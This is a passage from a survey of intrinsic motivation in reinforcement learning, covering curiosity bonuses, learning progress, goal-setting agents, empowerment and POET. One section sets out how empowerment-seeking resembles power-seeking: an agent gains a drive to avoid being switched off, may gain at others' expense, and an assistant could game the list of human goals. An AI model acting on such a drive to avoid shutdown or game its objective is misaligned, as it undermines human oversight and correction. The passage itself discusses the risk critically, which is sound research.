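In their large study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Without the television, agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach the goal, while agents rewarded only at the goal never found it. With the television, the curious agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

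Features learned by guessing actions, which Belikov describes as an easy workaround, do work for noise outside the agent's control. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the Doom image with static, and their agent still found the vest. But these features didn't solve the problem for the agents in the maze. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so recording it helps the network guess the action.

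The problem can also arise without a television. In the Atari experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Burda and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across. Random network distillation avoids this because the same picture always produces the same target numbers, though a television with an endless supply of new pictures might still attract the agent.

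Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which errors fall. An agent predicting coin flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, does best by always predicting 0.5. Its squared error is then 0.25 on every flip, so it makes no progress. A solvable yes-or-no puzzle may also start with an error of 0.25, but practice reduces it to 0.05, a gain of 0.20. An agent rewarded for error would end up with the coin, because the coin's error stays at 0.25 while the puzzle's falls. If it were rewarded for progress instead, it would practise the puzzle and leave once it stopped improving.

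Learning progress is hard to measure. Belikov gives a simple method, which subtracts the model's error after an update from its error before the update, on the same observation. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and the model raises its predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent receives a reward of 0.09. But the model's average error on future flips rises from 0.25 to 0.26 (half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36), so the agent was rewarded for an update that made its predictions worse.

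Testing the model on new flips would fix this, but someone must then decide which observations belong to the same activity and how long to average over them. Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues thought existing methods required too much computation to scale easily.

Rewarding learning progress also doesn't separate useful knowledge from trivia. An agent could make steady progress for years by memorising a telephone directory, which is why OMNI uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting. Belikov describes a related problem with rewarding agents for information gained about the world. Every throw of a fair die gives a reward of ln 6 (about 1.79), so an agent can "camp" beside the die indefinitely. Belikov doubts that the agent's reward alone can solve this and proposes making energy scarce,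 so that a hungry agent loses control of its movements and has to look for food. This would leave part of the solution to whoever designs the world.

### Curiosity in language models

Researchers have since used exploration bonuses to train language models. In a common form of this training, the model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and the model receives a reward if the answer is correct. Rewards are rare because the intermediate steps are not scored. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic motivation as one of five exploration strategies for such training.

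According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), the earlier bonuses from Pathak's method and random network distillation are awkward to transfer to language models because both need additional networks, which complicate training at that size. The paper's method instead computes a diversity bonus from the language model's own representations of text.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting how often a model had reasoned in a similar way. They turned each solution into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into cells, but most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts did little to distinguish them. The cells may have been too coarse, since *Evolving Language Models without Labels* improved results by rewarding distances between embeddings.

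Their replacement treats a solution as surprising if the model gave its words a low probability. The bonus B is the average of −log p over the words and word fragments in the solution, where p is the probability that the model gave to each. Left alone, this would reward gibberish, so Dai and colleagues limit it by the reward r for correctness:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

The constants ω and α set the strength of the bonus, and κ sets its ceiling. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω is 1 and κ is 3. With the bonus, the reward for a surprising answer can be at most 1.33 if it is correct and −0.67 if it is wrong. Unfamiliar correct solutions therefore get the highest rewards and confident mistakes the lowest, but the bonus can't raise the reward for a wrong answer above that for a correct one. The bonus is designed to shrink as training goes on.

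The full method also rewards disagreement among several estimates of future reward. It raised scores by about three percentage points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses a related signal, the model's uncertainty about its next word, and adds a capped term for it to encourage longer and deeper reasoning.

These methods are much less ambitious than playing Atari without a score. People still supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and curiosity only affects how the model searches for solutions.

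### Agents that set their own goals

An agent could instead set its own goals. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* describes agents that do this and use intrinsic rewards to choose which goals to practise. One such reward is learning progress. If the can robot's success at stacking two cans has just risen from 40% to 60%, while its success at stacking ten remains at zero, the robot should keep practising with two.

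In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CARL that practises goals in Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, which rises or falls depending on the cells around it. Some starting arrangements produce *solitons*, compact patterns that persist and often glide across the grid. Cvjetko and colleagues show on the project's companion website that a small random disturbance can turn a soliton, dissolve it, make it fill the grid, or change it into a different soliton.

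People used to find such patterns largely by adjusting settings and watching what happened. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* describes this reliance on human observation and aims to automate the search. Like most earlier methods, its method chooses the starting conditions and then lets the simulation run. CARL can instead intervene at every step by raising or lowering the values in a small circle of cells.

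Each training episode begins with a random draw of three things: a target for the total of all cell values, which Cvjetko and colleagues call mass, a cost for each intervention, and a rule for how the cells change. At every step the agent receives

r = −√(|M − τ|/N) − c

where M is the current mass, τ is the target, N is the number of cells, and c is the cost, which applies only if the agent intervenes. The grid has 4,096 cells. Being 25 units away from the target therefore costs about 0.078 per step. If an intervention costs 0.1, correcting the mass for a single step isn't worth it, but correcting it for two steps is. The cheapest way to hold the target is to create a pattern that keeps its own mass steady, and a soliton does that.

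CARL produced solitons most often when the target mass was between 100 and 150. For high targets, it sometimes made several solitons whose masses added up to the target. It did better than simple programs that added or removed mass as needed, and it found solitons under rules absent from its training. The researchers trained a second agent to steer solitons in chosen directions. Its average alignment with the target direction was 0.91 on solitons and directions seen in training, where 1 is perfect, and 0.76 when both were new. A person could guide a soliton through a maze by changing the target direction as it moved.

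Cvjetko and colleagues chose mass as the subject of CARL's goals, set the range from 0 to 200, and wrote the reward that measures success. They also hand-picked the 85 training rules, all already known to support solitons. CARL draws its goals uniformly at random from this range, without checking where it is making progress. Cvjetko and colleagues call the agent autotelic, a looser use of the term than in Colas and colleagues' survey.

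Still, nobody gave CARL a definition of a soliton or rewarded it directly for making one. The researchers applied a definition only afterwards, using a filter that ran each final pattern for another 5,000 steps and accepted it if some mass remained but filled less than 10% of the grid's capacity. They then inspected many of the accepted patterns to check that they were solitons. They acknowledge that the mass target "still reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia" and suggest intrinsic rewards or adaptive choice of goals to reduce this reliance. Choosing goals by learning progress would change how often CARL practises each target mass, but it couldn't produce a goal about a pattern's shape, because the goal space doesn't include shape.

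Designers of household robots may not want to give up this control. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, observe that most robots that learn open-endedly get their high-level purposes from designers, in code or another structured form. They want users to be able to supply purposes too. In their system, a person describes what they want in ordinary language, and language models turn the description into formulas for how urgently the robot should pursue each result. Once the user confirms that the system understood the request, the robot is free to discover its own goals and skills in response.

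## Empowerment, or seeking control over what happens next

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe later. An agent rewarded for prediction error may keep watching something it can't control, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment looks for places where its actions make a difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, propose it as a general guide for organisms and robots without a specific goal. They note that sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in much the same way, by giving each more options. In the board game Othello, counting the available moves is a good way to judge a position. Empowerment extends that count to any agent with actions and sensors.

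### How actions carry information

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to specify the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability, and someone who can't see its commands looks at where it ends up. If the motors always work, the observer can tell the command from the end point, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a quarter of the steps go the wrong way, the observer can only guess the command, and the mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits. It falls to zero if half the steps go the wrong way, because the end point is then unrelated to the command.

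For an action A and a later observation O,

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation for someone who doesn't know the action, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The difference is large when the agent's actions can lead to many different observations and each action has a predictable result. Television static is highly uncertain, but knowing the agent's action doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the difference is zero.

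Empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent could achieve. In the notation of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Klyubin and colleagues' definition is

Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions and Oₙ is the observation that directly follows them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence of actions at random, and the agent has to choose the whole sequence in advance.

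Because of the maximum, the agent's habits don't affect its empowerment. A robot that always sits still has the same empowerment as a restless one in the same spot. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) points out that assuming all actions are equally likely, though easier, is misleading when many actions have the same outcome. If 99 of 100 buttons do nothing and the last one opens a door, an agent that presses them all equally often transmits only 0.08 bits, because the door hardly ever opens. If it presses the last button half the time, it transmits 1 bit, which is the right value for a choice between two outcomes.

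Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In a noisy world, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. The algorithm starts with every action equally likely, finds the actions whose results stand out from the average, makes those actions more likely, and repeats until the value settles.

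### Five actions on a grid

For example, an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. If it moves into a wall, it stays put. The table shows its empowerment one step ahead with two different sensors.

| Position | Sensor reports row and column | Sensor reports column only |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |
| Against the north wall | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |
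| In a corner | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |

With the full sensor, an agent that seeks empowerment moves away from every wall. With the column sensor, it has no reason to leave the north wall, although it can do exactly as much there with either sensor.

Salge and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Klyubin's group put a box on a similar grid and calculated empowerment five steps ahead. When the agent could both push the box and see it, empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, every position scored the same. A box that wouldn't move lowered the scores around it by getting in the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

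Empowerment also depends on the horizon n. At the centre of a closed room of three squares by three, an agent looking one step ahead has 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. Looking two steps ahead, it can reach 9 squares in the room (3.17 bits) and 13 in the field (3.70 bits). But a longer horizon isn't always better. In a maze of 100 squares, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits for five steps, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. For 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so every position scores 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to move. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

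With a short horizon, the can-collecting robot could run out of power. Suppose its charger stands in an alcove with one way out. There the robot has a choice of two squares, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, compared with 2.32 bits on the open floor. A flat battery would reduce its empowerment to zero, but a robot looking one step ahead doesn't take that into account until its last step, so it stays out of the alcove.

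Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment universal because its formula is the same for every agent and every world, though the designer still decides what counts as control by choosing the sensors, actions and horizon. The choice of sensors is explicit in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), where a matrix called the sensor selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. This matrix has much the same role as the behaviour description in novelty search.

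Empowerment can guide the choice of sensors. In another experiment that Salge and colleagues recount, an evolutionary algorithm arranged an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment in a world where a chemical grew weaker with distance from a central point. Near the centre, the sensors ended up spread around it. Far away, they detected only the direction of the centre. The algorithm produced both layouts, but people had decided that the sensors would detect this chemical and had set a small penalty for each sensor.

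### From actions to skills

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Five actions make 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Belikov explains a common shortcut, in which a network looks at the situations before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The agent's reward is

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where q is the probability that the network gave to the action a, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent picks evenly among four moves and the network is always certain and right, the reward is 2 bits. If the network can do no better than chance, it is zero. On average this reward never exceeds the true empowerment, so it gives a cautious estimate.

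Pathak's curiosity method trains a similar network to guess the agent's actions, but uses it only to learn features. With empowerment, the agent gets more reward when its actions are easy to recognise from their effects.

The same idea can apply to whole ways of behaving. DIAYN, short for *Diversity Is All You Need*, is a method that Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, describe it as learning a set of policies that are varied and easy to tell apart from what the agent observes. It works roughly as follows:

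1. The program draws a skill number at random, say from 1 to 4.
2. The agent acts for a while, with that number as an extra input.
3. A second network sees the resulting situations, but not the number, and guesses which skill the agent was using.
4. The agent gets more reward the more confidently the network guesses right, plus some reward for keeping its actions varied.

With four skills, a situation can reveal at most 2 bits about the skill. A robot could reach that maximum by driving to a different corner of the room for each skill. Unlike novelty search, DIAYN needs no formula for the distance between two behaviours. But four skills that stop a centimetre apart would earn the same reward as four that stop in different corners, if the second network could distinguish them equally well. The designer also has to choose the number of skills and the second network's inputs.

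### Do people seek empowerment?

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues compared 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several kinds of artificial agent in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The people had up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score. One kind of agent was rewarded for visiting varied situations, and another, called NovelD, for moving from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones. A third was rewarded directly for achievements such as making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random. The trained agents had a million steps each, while the adults averaged about 2,700.

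Adults explored further than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on all five of the study's measures. NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map.

The researchers then calculated each player's entropy (variety of situations visited), information gain and empowerment. Adults who scored higher on any of the three tended to reach more achievements. For children this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain, possibly because children tried many actions that had no effect. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy might be the better guide early in exploration, with empowerment becoming more useful later.

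They also write that empowerment, along with the other two, appeared to drive human performance. The correlations are weak support for that, partly because of how the study measured empowerment. It built a table of what happened after each action in each situation a player met, treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, and added up the empowerment of all the situations. A player who gets further meets more situations and learns what more actions do, so the total goes up whatever the player's motive. The description of each situation also included the player's inventory, and many achievements consist of adding something to it.

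NovelD agents attained more empowerment than the children, although the agents were rewarded for something else, so high empowerment can be a by-product of exploring well. The study had no agents trained to seek empowerment, because calculating it at that scale took too much compute. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on how they described a situation. Their descriptions included the object in front of the player, the inventory and any improvement in health or hunger, but left out movement.

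Experiments on individual choices come closer to showing a motive. Lidayan and colleagues cite one in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions available. A game in which the most empowering choice differed from the most novel one would be a better test, because players' choices would show which they preferred.

The study also recorded what people said to themselves as they played. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and the correlation could also arise because keener players both talk about their goals and play better.

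### Twenty objectives in a simulated fly

Kutscher and colleagues could compare candidate motives with brain activity as well as behaviour. Researchers had earlier recorded the brains of fruit flies walking on a ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one small region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

The team trained agents in a detailed simulation of a fly's body, using 20 intrinsic rewards and no extrinsic one. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven actions: walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop or groom. After training, the team put the agents on a virtual ball and compared them with the real flies.

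Of the 20 methods, DIAYN matched the flies best overall. Its network's internal activity predicted turns well before they happened, and had a similar relation to forward and turning speed as activity in the fly's brain. Its skills also differed in how strongly they favoured one side, much as individual flies do. Some spread is unsurprising because DIAYN trains its skills to differ, but the other skill-learning algorithms tested matched the flies less well.

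This test is stricter than the one in Crafter because a candidate had to pass several comparisons at once. Some rewards produced realistic average turning without the early signal in the network, while several others did produce such a signal. Even so, the result is only a ranking of 20 candidates in one simulated body, whose walking and grooming came from recordings of real flies. DIAYN also did better than the four versions of plain empowerment that the team tested.

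Salge and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment from the hypothesis that they actually compute it. A match in behaviour supports at most the first. Brain activity similar to that of a DIAYN network makes it more plausible that organisms compute DIAYN's objective, but a network trained on a different reward might develop the same activity.

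### Measuring language-model agents

Empowerment can also be used to evaluate existing agents. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) want a way to assess language model agents without writing tasks and scoring rules for every ability. They measure *effective empowerment*, the average mutual information between the agent's action and the situation a random number of steps later, given the current situation.

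The main difficulty is that the same situation can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same place, but a program that counts strings of text would treat them as different places. The method, EELMA, therefore turns each text into an embedding. It trains networks to score how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without the action as an input, and estimates empowerment as the average difference between the two scores.

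In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact empowerment values are available, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. Song and colleagues also found a strong correlation between effective empowerment and average task performance in these games, web browsing and tool use.

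Effective empowerment drops the maximum from Klyubin and colleagues' definition, so it depends on what the agent actually does. If an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, its action carries no information beyond the situation, and its effective empowerment is zero however capable it is. In the games, the researchers gave each agent a randomly chosen goal, which kept its actions varied. The calculation doesn't use those goals, but they produced the behaviour it measures.

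The theoretical argument for linking empowerment to ability also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the possible situations. That is reasonable when the goals are random squares on a grid. In an office, a few outcomes matter a great deal and most don't matter at all, so an agent could have a lot of influence and still be poor at the job. The correlation is good evidence that the measure can be used to identify capable agents when nobody has written a test, but it can't show that they will do anything useful.

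### Options for what, and for whom?

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. But an agent that valued only its options would have a reason to leave a bottle closed, since it could open the bottle later and couldn't undo the opening. Empowerment measures readiness to act, but people eventually use an option and give up others by doing so.

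Empowerment also can't distinguish valuable options from trivial ones. A remote control with a hundred working channel buttons offers 6.64 bits in one step, nearly three times as much as open floor. An agent that seeks empowerment won't get stuck watching television static, but it could stay beside the remote indefinitely. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed for exploration and is better suited to complementing curiosity. They also warn that an agent maximising it won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options.

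A more serious worry is that empowerment resembles power-seeking. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites earlier work showing that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment makes something close to power the objective itself. Klyubin and colleagues' examples of options include money and social rank. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. Being switched off would likewise reduce a robot's empowerment to zero. Salge and colleagues add that when several agents share a world, one can sometimes gain empowerment only at another's expense.

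A designer can reduce the conflict by rewarding the agent for a person's empowerment instead of its own. *AvE* (2020) introduced a method for this and tested it with real users. Its assistant tries to increase how much the person can affect their surroundings, without guessing what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method uses a model's uncertainty to find the points where a person has a real decision to make, and helps the person reach them. An assistant for business letters might fill in the address and greeting, then stop where the writer has to decide what to offer.

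This answers part of the objection, because the agent no longer gains by collecting control for itself. But increasing the person's empowerment can conflict with what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls this perhaps the main risk, especially when pursuing one goal means giving up the ability to pursue others. Such an assistant might discourage someone from signing a long lease on a house they love. The paper also warns that designers have to decide whose empowerment to increase, and that changing one sign in the formula would make the assistant reduce that person's empowerment instead.

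Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment and still be useless to them. Suppose someone wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant can give them one of two control panels. The first has two buttons that reliably produce the two drinks, which gives the person 1 bit of empowerment. The second makes no drinks but can set a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, which gives them 10 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the second panel.

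Rewarding the assistant when events reveal what the person wanted doesn't solve the problem either. If someone swaps the wires behind the tea and coffee buttons, a person who keeps pressing the same buttons as before gets coffee when they want tea and tea when they want coffee. An observer who knows about the swap can still tell from the drink what the person wanted, so the mutual information between the two is unchanged, even though the person always gets the wrong drink.

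The alternative they examine, which Heitzig developed with Potham, starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal, it takes the probability that the person would reach it if they tried and raises that probability to a power. It then adds up the results and takes the logarithm. The working drink panel scores well and the lamp scores as badly as possible. A higher power gives more weight to reliability. With a power of 1, four goals that the person reaches half the time count as much as two that they always reach, but with a power of 2, the four count only half as much as the two.

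The assistant still doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but somebody has to list the possible goals and choose the power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't present this or any of their other measures as a safe objective on its own, and they note that an assistant rewarded for people's ability to reach their goals could game the choice of goals for the list.

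## POET, which invents obstacle courses and the walkers that cross them

Novelty search, curiosity and empowerment change what an agent seeks, but the agent still practises in a world that people built. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, also generates the worlds. In 2019, researchers at Uber AI Labs used it to produce obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. POET grew out of a simpler method that worked with mazes.

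### Mazes and solvers that keep each other alive

A *minimal criterion* is a threshold an individual must meet to reproduce, with no added advantage for exceeding it. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) takes the idea from nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. The method evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it.

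In a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks found varied routes through them, although nothing rewarded complexity or variety. Unlike novelty search, the program needed no behaviour description or archive. Designers still set the pass mark, though, and Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) had already studied its difficulty in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*.

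Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two weaknesses in the program. Once a network solves a maze, the program doesn't reward it for solving that maze better. The program also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to with a little practice, so mazes get harder only through random drift.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* applies minimal criteria to language models and has a similar limit, because its program removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. It also removes models that write gibberish, since random characters occasionally match a correct answer.

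### The walker, its reward and its obstacles

POET pairs each obstacle course with one walker and keeps training the walker on that course. The walker has a hull and two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. Ten laser rangefinders scan the terrain, and 14 other readings cover posture and movement. A neural network turns these 24 numbers into four motor commands.

People wrote the reward for each step:

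- If the walker falls, it gets −100 and the attempt ends.
- Otherwise it gets 130 × Δx − 5 × Δangle − 0.00035 × torque.

Here Δx is the distance moved forward, Δangle is the change in the hull's tilt, and torque is the effort of the motors. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a total of at least 230. Wang and colleagues chose that threshold because walkers that reached it moved reasonably efficiently.

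Five obstacle parameters make up the environment encoding:

| Parameter | Starting value | Change per mutation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Stair height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of stairs | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The program draws the size of each obstacle from a range of stump heights, gap widths or stair heights. POET can produce a rough course with high stumps and wide gaps, but never one with a ladder or a swinging door.

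### How a new course gets in

POET starts with flat ground and a walker whose network has random weights. It then repeats the following steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. The program finds the courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes 512 mutated copies of them, called children.
2. It tries the parent course's walker on each child, and discards the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
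3. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, applying novelty search's formula to the obstacle parameters, with the five nearest past and present courses as neighbours.
4. Starting with the most novel child, it tries all the current walkers, pairs the child with the best one, and admits it if the score is still between 50 and 300.
5. It trains every walker on its own course, by testing 512 slightly altered copies of its network and shifting the weights towards those that did well.
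6. It tests the walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

In the main experiments, POET kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. The paper is inconsistent about which children step 3 admits first when too many pass. In the main text, the program admits the lowest-scoring ones first, while in the supplement and the team's later paper it ranks them by novelty.

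Suppose a walker's course has three children, on which the walker scores 30, 120 and 310. The program discards the first as too hard and the third as too easy. The second moves on to step 3. Minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted this child if no current walker could solve it, but POET lets a walker practise on it.

POET can still drop the child course with a score of 120 as too easy if a walker from another course scores 305 on it in step 4. It never tries other walkers on the child course with a score of 30, so it may discard a course that one of them could already manage.

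### Could walkers learn the hard courses directly?

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. POET's walkers had scored at least 230 on all three.

The new walkers learned to walk up to an obstacle and freeze. Suppose a walker has earned 20 points when it reaches a gap, and could earn another 60 beyond it. Stopping leaves it with 20, while jumping leaves it with 80 if it succeeds and −80 if it falls, so jumping raises its expected score only if it succeeds more than 62.5% of the time. A walker that has never cleared such a gap is far below that rate, and the reward misleads it much as the dead end misled the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

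A stronger comparison trained walkers on a curriculum that began on flat ground. At each new stage, an obstacle parameter either stayed the same or rose one step towards its value in the target course. A walker moved to the next stage once it scored 200. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors.

Wang and colleagues graded each course by how many of three conditions it met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often succeeded on courses that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three, all of which POET had solved.

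This is good evidence that a direct route of rising difficulty can fail where a roundabout one succeeds, but weaker evidence that POET trains walkers efficiently. The curriculum's computing budget left out the computation that POET used on unrelated courses, and each of the three POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The target courses were also ones that POET had already solved. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone who needs a walker for a particular course has no assurance that POET will ever produce a course like it.

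Moving walkers between courses seems to account for much of POET's success. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without standing up fully. POET then made a new version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until, several hundred iterations later, it learned to stand and jump over them. When POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training. A person teaching a walker to cross flat ground would probably not have thought of adding stumps.

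In each run, the program evaluated about 19,000 possible replacements for a course's walker and made roughly half of them. To test whether the replacements helped, the researchers ran POET three more times without them. None of those runs solved a course that met all three conditions.

### What Enhanced POET replaced

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) wanted the algorithm to work on more than one kind of obstacle course. The original POET measured novelty using the obstacle parameters, so any new kind of world would have needed a new hand-written measure. The new version describes a course by how the walkers rank on it.

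The program tries all current and archived walkers on the course. It cuts off very low and very high scores, because differences among hopeless walkers or among competent ones say little about learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks and rescales these to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose there are three walkers:

| Course | Scores of A, B and C | Rescaled ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290, 250, 210 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
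| Gentle slope | 240, 200, 160 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 120, 70, 220 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |

The slope is harder than flat ground but ranks the walkers in the same order, so the distance between the two is zero. The stumps favour walker C and are √1.5, or about 1.22, from flat ground, so only they count as a new kind of challenge.

With the original obstacle parameters, this measure led to courses as varied and difficult as the hand-written one did, but took about 82% more computation. Wang and colleagues call it independent of the domain because nobody has to list the features of a course. But it depends on the hand-written reward, which now helps determine which courses are new as well as training the walkers. In their illustration, a walker that keeps one leg raised ranks last on flat ground, because it wastes energy, and first among high stumps. Without the penalty for torque, it might not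 rank last on flat ground, and the two courses would count as more alike.

Enhanced POET also replaced the five obstacle parameters with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Early networks are simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations add nodes and connections, so a network that produces smooth hills might later produce hills with small bumps. In principle such networks can produce any landscape at any level of detail, except those with tunnels or overhanging rocks, because they give only one height for each position.

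The third change was a measure of progress, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against every walker from the run so far, and if some walker later solves it. With the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations as the encoding ran out of new possibilities. With Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn.

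The count is a reasonable test of whether a system has stalled. It doesn't measure whether the new courses are worth having, because a thousand slightly different hillsides could each add one to the count.

Enhanced POET also made replacing a walker harder. A newcomer had to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, but the courses were as hard and varied as before and took a fifth less computation. Many of the original replacements had probably been due to luck.

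The team repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They used two learning algorithms and tried training both from scratch and with a curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to its full height. The budget now included the tests of other walkers on the ancestor courses, which partly answers the objection to the earlier comparison. Both approaches solved early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and training from scratch solved no late courses.

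### What stayed fixed

Both versions used the same walker body, the same reward for travelling from left to right, and the same score of 230 for solving a course. Enhanced POET's encoding allows far more landscapes than five parameters do, but they all still consist of ground to walk over. Wang and colleagues wrote that the idea of obstacle courses "will succumb to its own finitude". They expected discovery to end once no passable new terrain remained.

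Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) relaxed the restriction on the body in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, letting evolution change the widths and lengths of the walker's leg segments by up to 75%. They compared POET with permanently flat ground and with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through five courses. The bodies on POET's flat course stayed more varied than those under either alternative. However, walkers from the rotating curriculum coped well with many new courses, while POET's walkers coped mainly with courses similar to those they had already seen. They kept the score thresholds of 200 and 50 to 300, and again used a reward written by people.

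The 2019 paper argued that truly open-ended learning requires environments to change, "including ultimately the reward function", but left that last change for future work. Changing the terrain can make jumping necessary, but it can't make carrying something carefully or turning back worthwhile, because the reward function doesn't reward either.

### Choosing levels by regret

POET and its enhanced version are early examples in a larger field, much of which trains one general agent instead of a specialist for each course. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a game between a teacher that generates levels and a student that learns from them. The teacher scores each level and favours those with high scores, so if every level gets the same score, it is generating levels at random.

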